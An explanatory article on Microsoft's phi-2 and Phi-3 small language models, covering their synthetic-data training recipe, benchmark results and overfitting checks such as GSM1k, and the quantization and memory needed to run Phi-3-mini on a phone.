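# Microsoft's phi-2 and Phi-3 small language models

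## What are phi-2 and Phi-3, and how were they trained?

Microsoft released phi-2 in December 2023 and announced the Phi-3 family in April 2024. Both are small language models, which here means models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card. The leading models at the time had around a trillion. Microsoft argued that a small model can match a much larger one if its developers choose the training text carefully enough and use a larger model to write some of it.

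A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns it into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse. Microsoft post-trained Phi-3 but not phi-2. Synthetic data is training text that another language model wrote. The Phi models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their weights, but Microsoft has not released their training data. Others can still train the models further. *Fietje* (2024), for example, made a Dutch-language model by continuing phi-2's pre-training on 28 billion tokens of mostly Dutch text.

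### From phi-1 to Phi-4 and after

The phi series began in June 2023 with phi-1, a model for writing short Python functions. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that much of the code on the web is hard to learn from. A typical file depends on other files, only sets up constants and menus, or buries its one interesting algorithm in an undocumented function. They wanted training text that was as clear and instructive as a good textbook. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to everyday English with phi-1.5, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. Microsoft doubled the model's size with phi-2, and the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) covers three larger models, Phi-3-mini, Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium. The training tokens in the table below include repeated passes over the same text, and the last column roughly measures how long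 each model trained relative to its size.

| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | about 50 billion | about 40 |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | about 115 |
| phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 520 |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | about 870 |
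| Phi-3-small | April 2024 | 7 billion | 4.8 trillion | about 690 |
| Phi-3-medium | April 2024 | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | about 340 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | about 710 |

Phi-3.5, released later in 2024, handled other languages and long documents better. It also included a version that reads images and a 42-billion-parameter "mixture of experts" that uses 6.6 billion parameters per token. Microsoft followed Phi-4 with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, which MSPowerUser covered in February 2025 in *Phi-4-mini, Microsoft's new next-gen small model, has finally arrived*, and a set of reasoning models that spring. In 2026 it added Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, an open-weight model for images and text. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft trained it on about 200 billion tokens of multimodal data. Microsoft has also begun replacing Phi models in its own products.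 *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company replaced Phi-4-mini in its Edge browser with Aion Instruct, an open-weight model of 2.3 billion parameters. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026), published the same month, describes the plan to move Windows from its built-in Phi model to Aion Instruct.

### The data recipe

The training method starts with filtering data. For phi-1, Gunasekar and colleagues had about 35 million Python files and samples, totaling about 35 billion tokens, from a public collection of code and the question site StackOverflow. They asked GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 of these by how much each would teach a beginner. In *The Surprising Power of Small Language Models*, a Microsoft talk, Javaheripi estimates that having GPT-4 rate all the Python code in the public collection would have cost around $1 million.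 So the team trained a cheap classifier on GPT-4's ratings and used it to filter the rest, which left about 6 billion tokens.

Next, a larger model generates new text. For phi-1, GPT-3.5 produced just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and another 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. Because a language model returns much the same book when given the same prompt many times, the team varied the topic and intended reader for the textbooks and the function names for the exercises. For phi-1.5, Li and colleagues chose 20,000 topics as starting points, added samples of web text to the prompts for variety, and generated roughly 20 billion tokens on science, daily life and how people think.

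Gunasekar and colleagues also measured the effect of each step using HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code plateaued at 12%, even after about 200 billion tokens. On the filtered code, it reached 18% in well under half as many training steps, and with the textbooks added it reached 20%. For the full-size phi-1, the largest gain came from the exercises. A short extra round of training on them raised its score from 29% to 51%.

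Microsoft scaled up this approach for phi-2. Microsoft Research's announcement post, *Phi-2*, describes a mixture of synthetic text and web text filtered for educational value. Training covered 1.4 trillion tokens in several passes and took 14 days on 96 Nvidia A100 chips, about 32,000 chip-hours.

The post also credits the transfer of knowledge from phi-1.5. A model's weights normally start as random numbers, but the team started phi-2 from phi-1.5's weights. Javaheripi's slides show the method on phi-1, growing a 350-million-parameter version to 1.3 billion. The larger network has 24 layers instead of 20, and each layer is twice as wide, so the old weights do not fill it. One version of the method copies them in and leaves the remaining weights random. Another, called tiling, repeats the old weights until they fill the larger network. Phi-1 scored 55.5% on HumanEval with tiling, compared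 with 50.6% from a random start. For phi-2, the slides report a gain of 0 to 6.7% from reusing phi-1.5's weights, depending on the test.

Microsoft pre-trained Phi-3 in two phases. The first used mostly web text to teach general knowledge and language. The second combined a more strictly filtered subset of that web text with synthetic data to teach logical reasoning and various specialised skills. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) later added that most of the tokens went into the first phase, and that synthetic text made up most of the second. Most of Phi-3's training data therefore came from the web, though it was unusually selectively filtered. The popular idea of a model trained on machine-written textbooks fits phi-1.5 much better.

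### The "data optimal regime"

Microsoft filtered facts as well as junk out of Phi-3's training data. Its example is the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day, which might be useful training text for a frontier model but would take up capacity in Phi-3-mini that Microsoft wanted for reasoning. Microsoft calls training text that suits the model's size the "data optimal regime". In a footnote, Microsoft acknowledges that "optimal" is an aspiration and that nobody has shown the mixture to be the best one.

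The evidence is a single plot of model size against error rate on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, with both axes logarithmic. One series consists of phi-1.5, phi-2, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-small, and the other of Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. A steeper line means that accuracy improves more as size increases, and a lower line means fewer errors at the same size.

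The Llama-2 and Phi series vary different things. All the Llama-2 models trained on the same fixed data, so the largest had a tenth as many tokens per parameter as the smallest. The Phi models differ in size, training text and length of training, which rises from about 115 tokens per parameter for phi-1.5 to 870 for Phi-3-mini. The two older Phi models also had no post-training. A line through the four Phi models therefore reflects seven months of overall progress at Microsoft and can't show how much the data contributed.

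Phi-3-medium is not on the plot. Microsoft found that scores on some benchmarks improved much less between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion. The MMLU score rose about seven points from 3.8 to 7 billion parameters, but only about two from 7 to 14 billion. Microsoft tentatively suggests that its data mixture still needed work to suit a 14-billion-parameter model. The theory would predict this, because Microsoft had pruned the text for smaller models. But Phi-3-medium was also trained on only half as many tokens per parameter as Phi-3-small, which could produce the same result. Other differences between the two models also complicate the comparison. Phi-3-medium is an enlarged Phi-3-mini, whereas Phi-3-small has its own tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a different attention design and an extra 10% of multilingual data.

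### Data or long training?

In a sample conversation in Microsoft's Phi-3 report, the user tells Phi-3-mini that its near-ChatGPT ability came "solely by changing the training data". Another possible explanation is the amount of training text relative to model size, shown in the last column of the table. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best use of a fixed amount of training compute was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Microsoft used 26 times that ratio for phi-2 and 43 times for Phi-3-mini.

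The rule is for finding the best model for a given training budget. For a developer who wants the best model that fits on a phone, it makes sense to fix the model's size and train past the rule's token count, since more tokens keep helping, though by less and less. Microsoft calls this the "over-train regime" and presents its own focus on data quality as an alternative. Judging by the token counts, Phi-3-mini used both. Some of its strength very probably comes from the long training run, and any developer with enough text and chips could have gotten that part without synthetic textbooks.

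Training length alone does not explain the early models' results, though. The 350-million-parameter model that stalled at 12% on unfiltered code was trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, more than phi-2. In a broader test, Li and colleagues trained three models of identical size and design, one on filtered web text alone, one almost entirely on synthetic text (phi-1.5), and one on a mixture. On grade-school maths problems, the web-only model scored under 3%, phi-1.5 scored 40% and the mixed model scored 45%. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test that relies more on memorised knowledge, all three scored within a point of one another, at about 48%.

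Even that test has weaknesses. The mixed model trained on 300 billion tokens and phi-1.5 on 150 billion, and Li and colleagues give no figure for the web-only model. Contamination, meaning test questions or close copies of them in the training data, could also produce a gain of nearly 40 points on one style of question. The evidence for Phi-3 is weaker still, because Microsoft compared Phi-3-mini with other companies' finished models, which differ from it in training text, training length and post-training.

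A larger model did the rating and writing. Abdin and colleagues say that the Phi models before Phi-4 largely "distill the capabilities of a teacher model", meaning that they were trained on a larger model's output, and name GPT-4 as the teacher. If they are right, the benefit of "better data" comes partly from OpenAI's far more expensive training run, which phi-2's 32,000 chip-hours don't include. So it is too strong to credit the data "solely". Microsoft never did so for phi-2, because it listed the reuse of phi-1.5's weights alongside the data as one of its two key insights.

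### Rebuilding the recipe outside Microsoft

Microsoft never released the training data, and Gunasekar and colleagues left out some details of how they generated the synthetic part "for proprietary reasons", so outsiders cannot simply repeat the training. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried to recreate the data and in February 2024 released Cosmopedia, a public set of over 30 million machine-written textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles. Basheer (2024) reported in *Hugging Face Releases World’s Largest Open Synthetic Dataset* that phi-1.5 inspired Cosmopedia and that Mixtral, an open-weight model, generated the text.

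Cosmopedia contains 25 billion tokens, close to the roughly 20 billion that Li and colleagues generated. Producing it took more than 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Training phi-1.5 took about 1,500 hours on an older chip, so generating the data can take several times as much compute as training the model. Hugging Face's main lesson was that the prompts have to cover many topics with few duplicates, as Gunasekar and colleagues had already found. Hugging Face also trained a one-billion-parameter model on Cosmopedia. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, cites Cosmopedia and the Phi models as proof that models under 2 billion parameters can beat much larger ones when they train on a mix of synthetic and raw text. This supports the approach used for phi-1.5, but doesn't show what happens in training runs of trillions of tokens,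 like those of phi-2 and Phi-3.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports a more controlled test. The researchers trained over 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, using the same training procedure. They compared a baseline of unfiltered web text with two kinds of synthetic data, both generated by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One kind was Phi-style textbook chapters written from scratch. The other was existing web pages rephrased either as clean, encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers. They compared the results using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on.

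Models trained on textbooks alone did clearly worse than models trained on ordinary web text. A mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture of two-thirds textbooks and one-third web text stayed behind. The advantage of the better mixture seemed to shrink as the models grew. In a finer search, the best share of textbooks was often under 5% for small models trained on little data, and it rose with scale. Rephrased web pages worked much better than textbooks. When they made up a third of the text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than on web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Using a larger model to rephrase the pages did not reliably help. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave better results than text from a 3-billion one, but text from a 70-billion model was no better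 than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse.

Training phi-1.5 almost entirely on synthetic text looks like a bad choice by this measure, and training Phi-3 mostly on web data looks more sensible. But Kang and colleagues measured loss on general English and left out code and mathematics, where Microsoft had found its largest gains. They list the lack of benchmark tests among their limitations. Their textbook chapters were also short, averaging about 450 tokens, which may matter. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that organising synthetic textbooks at the level of the whole book improves them as data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training.

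### What Phi-4 changed

For Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues kept the architecture of Phi-3-medium almost unchanged but rebuilt the training data. Synthetic text became the largest share of the pre-training data, and they repeated it many more times than any other data.

| Source of text | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code (raw and synthetic) | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
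| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Books, papers and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The team built 50 types of synthetic data set, most of which started from human-written text. It took passages from web pages, books and code and had a model turn them into exercises or discussions, then criticise and revise its own drafts. It also took questions from forums and websites and had a model answer each one several times. The team discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too vague if the answers were completely inconsistent. It ran synthetic code to check that it worked.

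Abdin and colleagues also suggest why such text should help. A person writing up a maths solution may put the answer first, having found it by trial and error, so a model learning to predict the next token must produce the answer before any of the reasoning. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so the steps in its text come in an order that another model can learn.

The team's tests showed that removing facts from the training data weakened a model's general knowledge. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone, and it scored 12 points higher than Phi-3-medium on HumanEval but almost 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When half of the data was rewritten web pages, the TriviaQA score was about 8 points lower. Models trained without ordinary web text also made up more false statements. Because of these results, the team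 put knowledge-heavy web pages back into the final mixture, even though mixtures with more synthetic text scored slightly higher on average.

The same report comes closest to isolating the effect of the data mixture. The team trained models on one trillion tokens each, keeping a quarter of the text fixed and changing only the proportions of synthetic, rewritten and ordinary web text in the rest. Averaged over eight benchmarks, an even split scored 2.2 points below the final mixture, and the version with the most synthetic text scored 0.8 points above it. Microsoft had already filtered or generated the text, so the runs provide little evidence about how curated text compares with raw web text. On the same eight benchmarks, before post-training, Phi-4 beat Phi-3-medium by about five points, but it had also trained on twice as many tokens.

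## Do the benchmark scores hold up?

Microsoft's case for phi-2 and Phi-3 rests mainly on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They include MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (Python problems), TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic). The table gives Microsoft's own results, in per cent, alongside those of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 45 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT.

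| Test | phi-2 | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-medium | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| GSM8K | 61.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 | 64.7 | 78.1 |
| HumanEval | 59.0 | 58.5 | 62.2 | 37.8 | 62.2 |
| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 64.0 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 85.8 |

According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, Phi-3-mini rivals Mixtral and GPT-3.5. It beat Mixtral on 10 of the report's 20 main benchmarks and GPT-3.5 on 5, so the claim is fair for Mixtral and slightly overstated for GPT-3.5. Compared with phi-2, Phi-3-mini is far better at maths and exam questions but no better on HumanEval.

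Microsoft ran all the models through the same in-house software and did not tune the prompts for Phi-3. It left out two hash signs before each question, even though it had noticed that adding them clearly raised Phi-3-mini's scores on many tests. Leaving them out was fair to the other models, but the gain shows how much a score can depend on formatting. When Abdin and colleagues later tested Phi-3-medium on HumanEval with OpenAI's software, it scored 67.8, more than five points above the figure in the table, so a lead of two or three points means little.

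### Phi-2 against a model 25 times its size

In the phi-2 announcement, Microsoft Research claimed that the model did better on "coding and math" than Meta's Llama-2-70B, which is about 25 times larger. In Microsoft's own table, phi-2 scored higher on coding (53.7 to 38.3) but lower on maths (61.1 to 64.1). Its average over the two is higher, which may be what Microsoft meant. Llama-2-70B scored higher on the other three groups of tests, narrowly on common sense and by five to seven points on language understanding and a set of hard reasoning tasks.

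Phi-2's comparisons with models nearer its size hold up better. It beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 in all five benchmark groups, though by only a tenth of a point on language understanding, and it beat Mistral 7B in four. Microsoft still repeated the stronger claim four months later, writing in the Phi-3 report that phi-2 had "matched the performance of models 25 times larger".

### GSM1k, a test on new problems

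The answers to public benchmarks are online, so a model may score highly partly because it saw them in training. The best outside check on the Phi models comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a test of 1,205 new problems modelled on those in GSM8K. Human annotators wrote all the problems without help from language models. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team also matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K, and kept the problems private.

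The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, so the team checked this in three ways. First, 19 paid annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from sets of five, where the other four came from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k's problems may be slightly easier. Finally, two older models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both tests. This check is weak because such models solve very few problems of either kind. GPT-2, for example, solved under 1%.

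A model that does better on the public questions than on equivalent new ones is overfitted to the benchmark. The table shows the results for the Phi models and two others. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of each Phi-3 model, one that accepts up to 4,000 tokens and one that accepts up to 128,000. The last column gives the gap with a differently worded prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K. The gaps are in percentage points and were calculated from unrounded scores.

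| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4K) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (128K) | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium (4K) | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium (128K) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 | −1.7 |

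Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Phi family is systematically overfitted, because almost every model in it shows a gap in the same direction. They say the same of the Mistral family. A small model from the Chinese company 01.AI lost 8 points, more than any Phi model, and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost about as much as phi-2.

On tests of this size, chance is an unlikely explanation for gaps above roughly three or four points. Phi-2's gap is six points with the standard prompt, well above that threshold, but just below it with the other prompt. The evidence of overfitting is weaker for Phi-3. Its gaps average about two points across the four versions and both prompts, and the versions with the largest gaps under one prompt have small gaps under the other. Some overfitting is likely, since seven of the eight gaps are positive, but it is small compared with the roughly 20-point difference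 between Phi-3-mini and phi-2.

Microsoft's comparison with GPT-3.5 holds up, at least for this kind of maths. On the new problems Phi-3-mini scored 74.8 and GPT-3.5 scored 75.0, and with the other prompt Phi-3-mini scored higher. Phi-2 does less well against Llama-2-70B, which it slightly beat on GSM8K with the standard prompt but trailed by four points on GSM1k.

### Why the gap is not just memorisation

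Phi-2 solved just over half of the new problems in GSM1k, which it cannot have seen. A model that had only memorised the answers to GSM8K would fail on these problems, so phi-2 had learned to do this kind of arithmetic, though its GSM8K score overstated how well it could do it.

To find out whether leaked questions caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. A model usually assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the test higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was moderate. One maths model had a seven-point gap but assigned the text fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in their public training data. Leaks are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for overfitting. Zhang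 and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit indirectly, by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it.

The Phi models could plausibly have become unusually good at short word problems without seeing any test questions, because Microsoft trained them on large amounts of synthetic text meant to teach reasoning. GSM1k would reveal only part of that advantage, since its problems deliberately share GSM8K's style. It doesn't measure how well phi-2 handles maths problems that look different.

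Outright copying has since become easier to demonstrate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that several recent models, before post-training, reproduce test questions together with their reference answers. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, solved a HumanEval problem and then continued with the next problems in order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval. The method needs only a model's output, so anyone could apply it to phi-2. But it counts only complete matches, so finding none would not rule out paraphrased questions or training data written in the style of the test.

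### Microsoft's replies

When it released phi-2, Microsoft acknowledged that benchmarks can leak into training data and pointed to the checks it had done on phi-1. Gunasekar and colleagues had searched the roughly 880,000 synthetic exercises used in the last stage of phi-1's training for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a HumanEval question. Four questions had a match, and on inspection all four were coincidences.

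Microsoft's researchers then used a looser measure, which compares the meaning and structure of code, to find exercises that resembled HumanEval problems. They removed up to 354,000 of these exercises and retrained phi-1. Its score fell from 50.6% to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% of StarCoder, an open-weight coding model 12 times its size. This test is much stronger than searching for copied text, and the result is good evidence that phi-1 had not simply memorised solutions.

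All of phi-1's lead over StarCoder on HumanEval came from problems that resembled its training exercises. Under the strictest definition of a close match, 71 of the 164 problems had one among the exercises. Phi-1 solved 82% of those and StarCoder 58%. On the other 93, phi-1 solved 27% and StarCoder 29%. Retraining phi-1 without the closest matches only lowered its score on the 71 problems to 75%, so near-copies explain little of that score. More likely, the exercises made phi-1 a specialist in the sort of problem HumanEval contains.

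A separate team, which had no access to the exercises or the finished model, also wrote 50 deliberately unusual coding problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score "significantly higher", but a one-point lead on 50 problems is too small to support that. Phi-1 had led by 17 points on HumanEval, though the two leads are not strictly comparable because GPT-4 gave partial credit and HumanEval does not. Matching a model 12 times larger is still impressive, but it is a more modest result than the HumanEval score suggested.

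This work does not answer the GSM1k result, because none of it covers maths and phi-2 trained on far more text than phi-1. Microsoft also replied that it had tested phi-2 on internal data sets, where phi-2 beat Mistral 7B on average and Mistral 7B beat all the Llama-2 models, including the largest. This is relevant evidence if the test questions were private, but Microsoft published neither the questions nor the scores, so nobody outside the company can check it.

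Microsoft provided better evidence for Phi-4. Abdin and colleagues tested it on the November 2024 rounds of the AMC-10 and AMC-12, American school maths contests that took place after they had collected all the training data. They also fixed the training settings before running the test. Over 100 attempts at each of the four contest papers, Phi-4's average score was higher than those of other models of its size and some much larger ones. The comparison left out models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. One of those, QwQ, averaged 124.5 out of 150, using about four times as many tokens as Phi-4.

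The contest result makes it unlikely that contamination explains Phi-4's maths scores. Contamination could still explain the earlier models' scores, since those models had different training data and, as Abdin and colleagues acknowledge, a weaker process for removing test questions. They also concede that standard methods, which look for shared runs of words, can miss rephrased questions. This is a bigger concern for Phi than for most models because language models wrote and rewrote so much of its training text.

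The same report describes PhiBench, a benchmark the Phi-4 team wrote with original questions on coding, maths and other skills. Phi-3-medium was 4 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on MMLU but 15 points behind on PhiBench. The wider gap need not mean contamination, because the two tests measure different things, but it does suggest that Phi-3 compared better with other models on the best-known benchmarks than on less familiar tasks.

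### What users preferred

LMArena's *Text Arena* ranks models by having people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, so there is no fixed answer key to leak. Ratings work as in chess, and a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. These are the site's overall text ratings as of October 2025.

| Model | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
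| Phi-4 | 1272 | ±8 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 1221 | ±13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1214 | ±6 |
| Phi-3-medium (4K) | 1208 | ±8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1206 | ±7 |
| Phi-3-small | 1183 | ±9 |
| Phi-3-mini (4K, June 2024 update) | 1170 | ±11 |
| Phi-3-mini (4K, original) | 1147 | ±9 |

The original Phi-3-mini is rated 74 points below GPT-3.5, so voters would prefer Phi-3-mini's answer about 40% of the time. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, Microsoft had reported nearly equal scores of 8.38 out of 10 for Phi-3-mini and 8.35 for GPT-3.5. Phi-3-medium roughly ties with Mixtral and GPT-3.5 in the votes, although it clearly beat both on MMLU and GSM8K. Judged by the votes, each Phi-3 model performs like a somewhat smaller or older model than its exam scores suggest.

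People vote partly on tone and layout, so votes don't measure ability alone. Part of the shortfall may also come from the models following instructions poorly. Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-3-medium scored 57.9 on IFEval, which checks whether an answer meets requirements such as a set format, while Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model of the same size, scored 78.7. They attribute Phi-4's similar weakness partly to synthetic data that focused on questions and reasoning.

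*phi-3-mini 3.8B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database, ranks Phi-3-mini 18th of the 53 models the group tracked at the time of release, which is high for such a small model. But the entry's individual scores match Microsoft's own after rounding, so the ranking is not an independent check.

### Facts, other languages and long documents

Microsoft acknowledges that Phi-3 is weak at recalling facts. Phi-3-mini scored 64.0 on TriviaQA, compared with 85.8 for GPT-3.5. Microsoft says a model this small "does not have the capacity" to store many facts. But size can't be the whole reason, because Phi-3-small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3-mini and scored only 58.1. Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as Phi-3-small, scored 75.2. Microsoft's decision to filter facts out of the training text probably accounts for much of the difference.

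Microsoft's proposed remedy is to connect the model to a search engine. In the Phi-3 report's example, Phi-3-mini answers a question about the 2026 Winter Olympics wrongly on its own but correctly with search results. Microsoft gives only this one example and does not report how often search fixes such errors. Search also requires an internet connection, which a model running offline on a phone may not have. Microsoft was more cautious by the time of Phi-4. Abdin and colleagues write that search would help but could not eliminate invented facts, and that Phi-4 sometimes makes up a biography when asked about a plausible-sounding name.

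Their results also show why a low score on a test of facts can be hard to interpret. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3.0 and Phi-3-medium 7.6, against 39.4 for GPT-4o. Phi-4 did worse than Phi-3-medium partly because the team had trained it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. The scoring gives little credit for declining, even though most users would rather have no answer than a false one.

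Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini mostly on English. On a version of MMLU in other languages, it averaged 47.3, more than 20 points below its English score. Phi-3.5-mini, which had more multilingual training, scored 55.4 with the same number of parameters. The much larger mixture-of-experts model, Phi-3.5-MoE, scored 69.9, so capacity seems to matter as well as training data.

Phi-3.5-mini can accept up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, but it does not use all of that text reliably. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information scattered through a long input. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 94.3 at 4,000 tokens to 87.1 at 32,000 and 63.6 at 128,000. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell less, from 95.5 to 77.0. Microsoft suspects that the middle stage of Phi-3.5-mini's training included too little high-quality long text, a problem that better data could fix without a larger model.

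## What did it take to put Phi-3 on a phone and release its weights?

A phone has to hold a model's weights in memory while the model runs. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion weights, and Microsoft trained it using 16 bits, or two bytes, for each, so they take up 7.6 GB. Microsoft tested the model on an iPhone 14 with Apple's A16 chip, according to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*. Only the Pro versions had that chip, and they have 6 GB of memory, some of which the operating system and other apps need, so Microsoft had to shrink the model first.

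### Fitting the weights into memory

Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. A typical method splits the weights into small groups, finds the range of values in each group and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 points across that range. The phone stores a 4-bit code for each weight and a scale for each group, then uses them to rebuild approximate weights as it computes.

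Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion weights take up 1.9 GB at half a byte each. Microsoft reports about 1.8 GB, probably because it counted in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger. The quantization scales add a little more. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 5.4 GB | 1.4 GB |
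| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 7.6 GB | 1.9 GB |
| Phi-3-small | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 42 billion | 84 GB | 21 GB |

Phi-3-medium would not fit on the test phone even at 4 bits. Phi-3.5-MoE uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so the device still has to keep all 42 billion available.

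### Working memory

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. To generate a token, it uses information from the earlier tokens, weighted by their relevance. Each layer of the network therefore stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token. The model uses one list, the key, to calculate how relevant that token is, and the other, the value, holds the information to pass on. Storing these lists avoids recalculating them at every step, but they take up more memory as the text gets longer.

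A copy of Phi-3-mini's configuration file on Hugging Face shows 32 layers, each 3,072 numbers wide. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which look back at earlier tokens in parallel, and every head has its own keys and values. Storing the keys and values for one token therefore takes 2 × 32 × 3,072 numbers, or about 0.39 MB at 16 bits. A conversation of 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words, adds 0.4 GB. At the standard model's limit of 4,096 tokens, the total is 1.6 GB, nearly as much as the quantized weights. The long-context version accepts 128,000 tokens, but that would take about 50 GB, so a phone could run it only on much shorter texts.

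Microsoft's later small models need far less working memory. In Phi-4-mini, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, several attention heads share each set of keys and values, leaving 8 sets per layer. Aion Instruct, the successor to the Phi models in Edge and Windows, reduces memory further. Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of Microsoft's model card, lists 28 layers with 8 sets each. In 21 of those layers, attention covers only the last 2,048 tokens, so their storage stops growing beyond that length. The table shows the working memory these designs imply at 16 bits. The longer length is included for comparison, since the standard Phi-3-mini cannot accept that much text.

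| Model | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 1.6 GB | 12.9 GB |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.5 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Aion Instruct | 0.3 GB | 1.1 GB |

Phi-3-small already used some of these savings. Four of its heads share each set of keys, and in every second layer each head skips some blocks of the earlier text. Different heads skip different blocks, so together they still cover all of it. Microsoft had to write special software for training and running the model to make this faster in practice. Phi-3-mini, by contrast, has a similar structure to Meta's Llama-2 and uses the same tokenizer, so developers could run it with software they already had for Llama-2. That probably helped it spread more than a cleverer design would have.

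### Speed on the phone

The quantized Phi-3-mini ran on the iPhone with no internet connection and generated more than 12 tokens a second, or about nine words, which is faster than most people read.

Quantization makes the model faster as well as smaller. To produce each token, the chip has to read nearly all the weights from memory, so generating 12 tokens a second requires reading about 23 GB of weights every second. At that rate, 16-bit weights would allow only about three tokens a second, even on a phone with enough memory to hold them.

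Microsoft's only evidence from the phone is this speed. It gives no figures for battery use, heat, or the delay while the model reads a long prompt. Its headline claim combines two findings, that Phi-3-mini rivals GPT-3.5 on some tests and that it can run on a phone. But the phone ran a copy rounded to 4 bits, and Microsoft doesn't give benchmark scores for that copy or say how much accuracy it lost in rounding. Local Model Watch similarly advises readers to check the quality of quantized copies of Aion Instruct separately from Microsoft's official scores.

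### Licences

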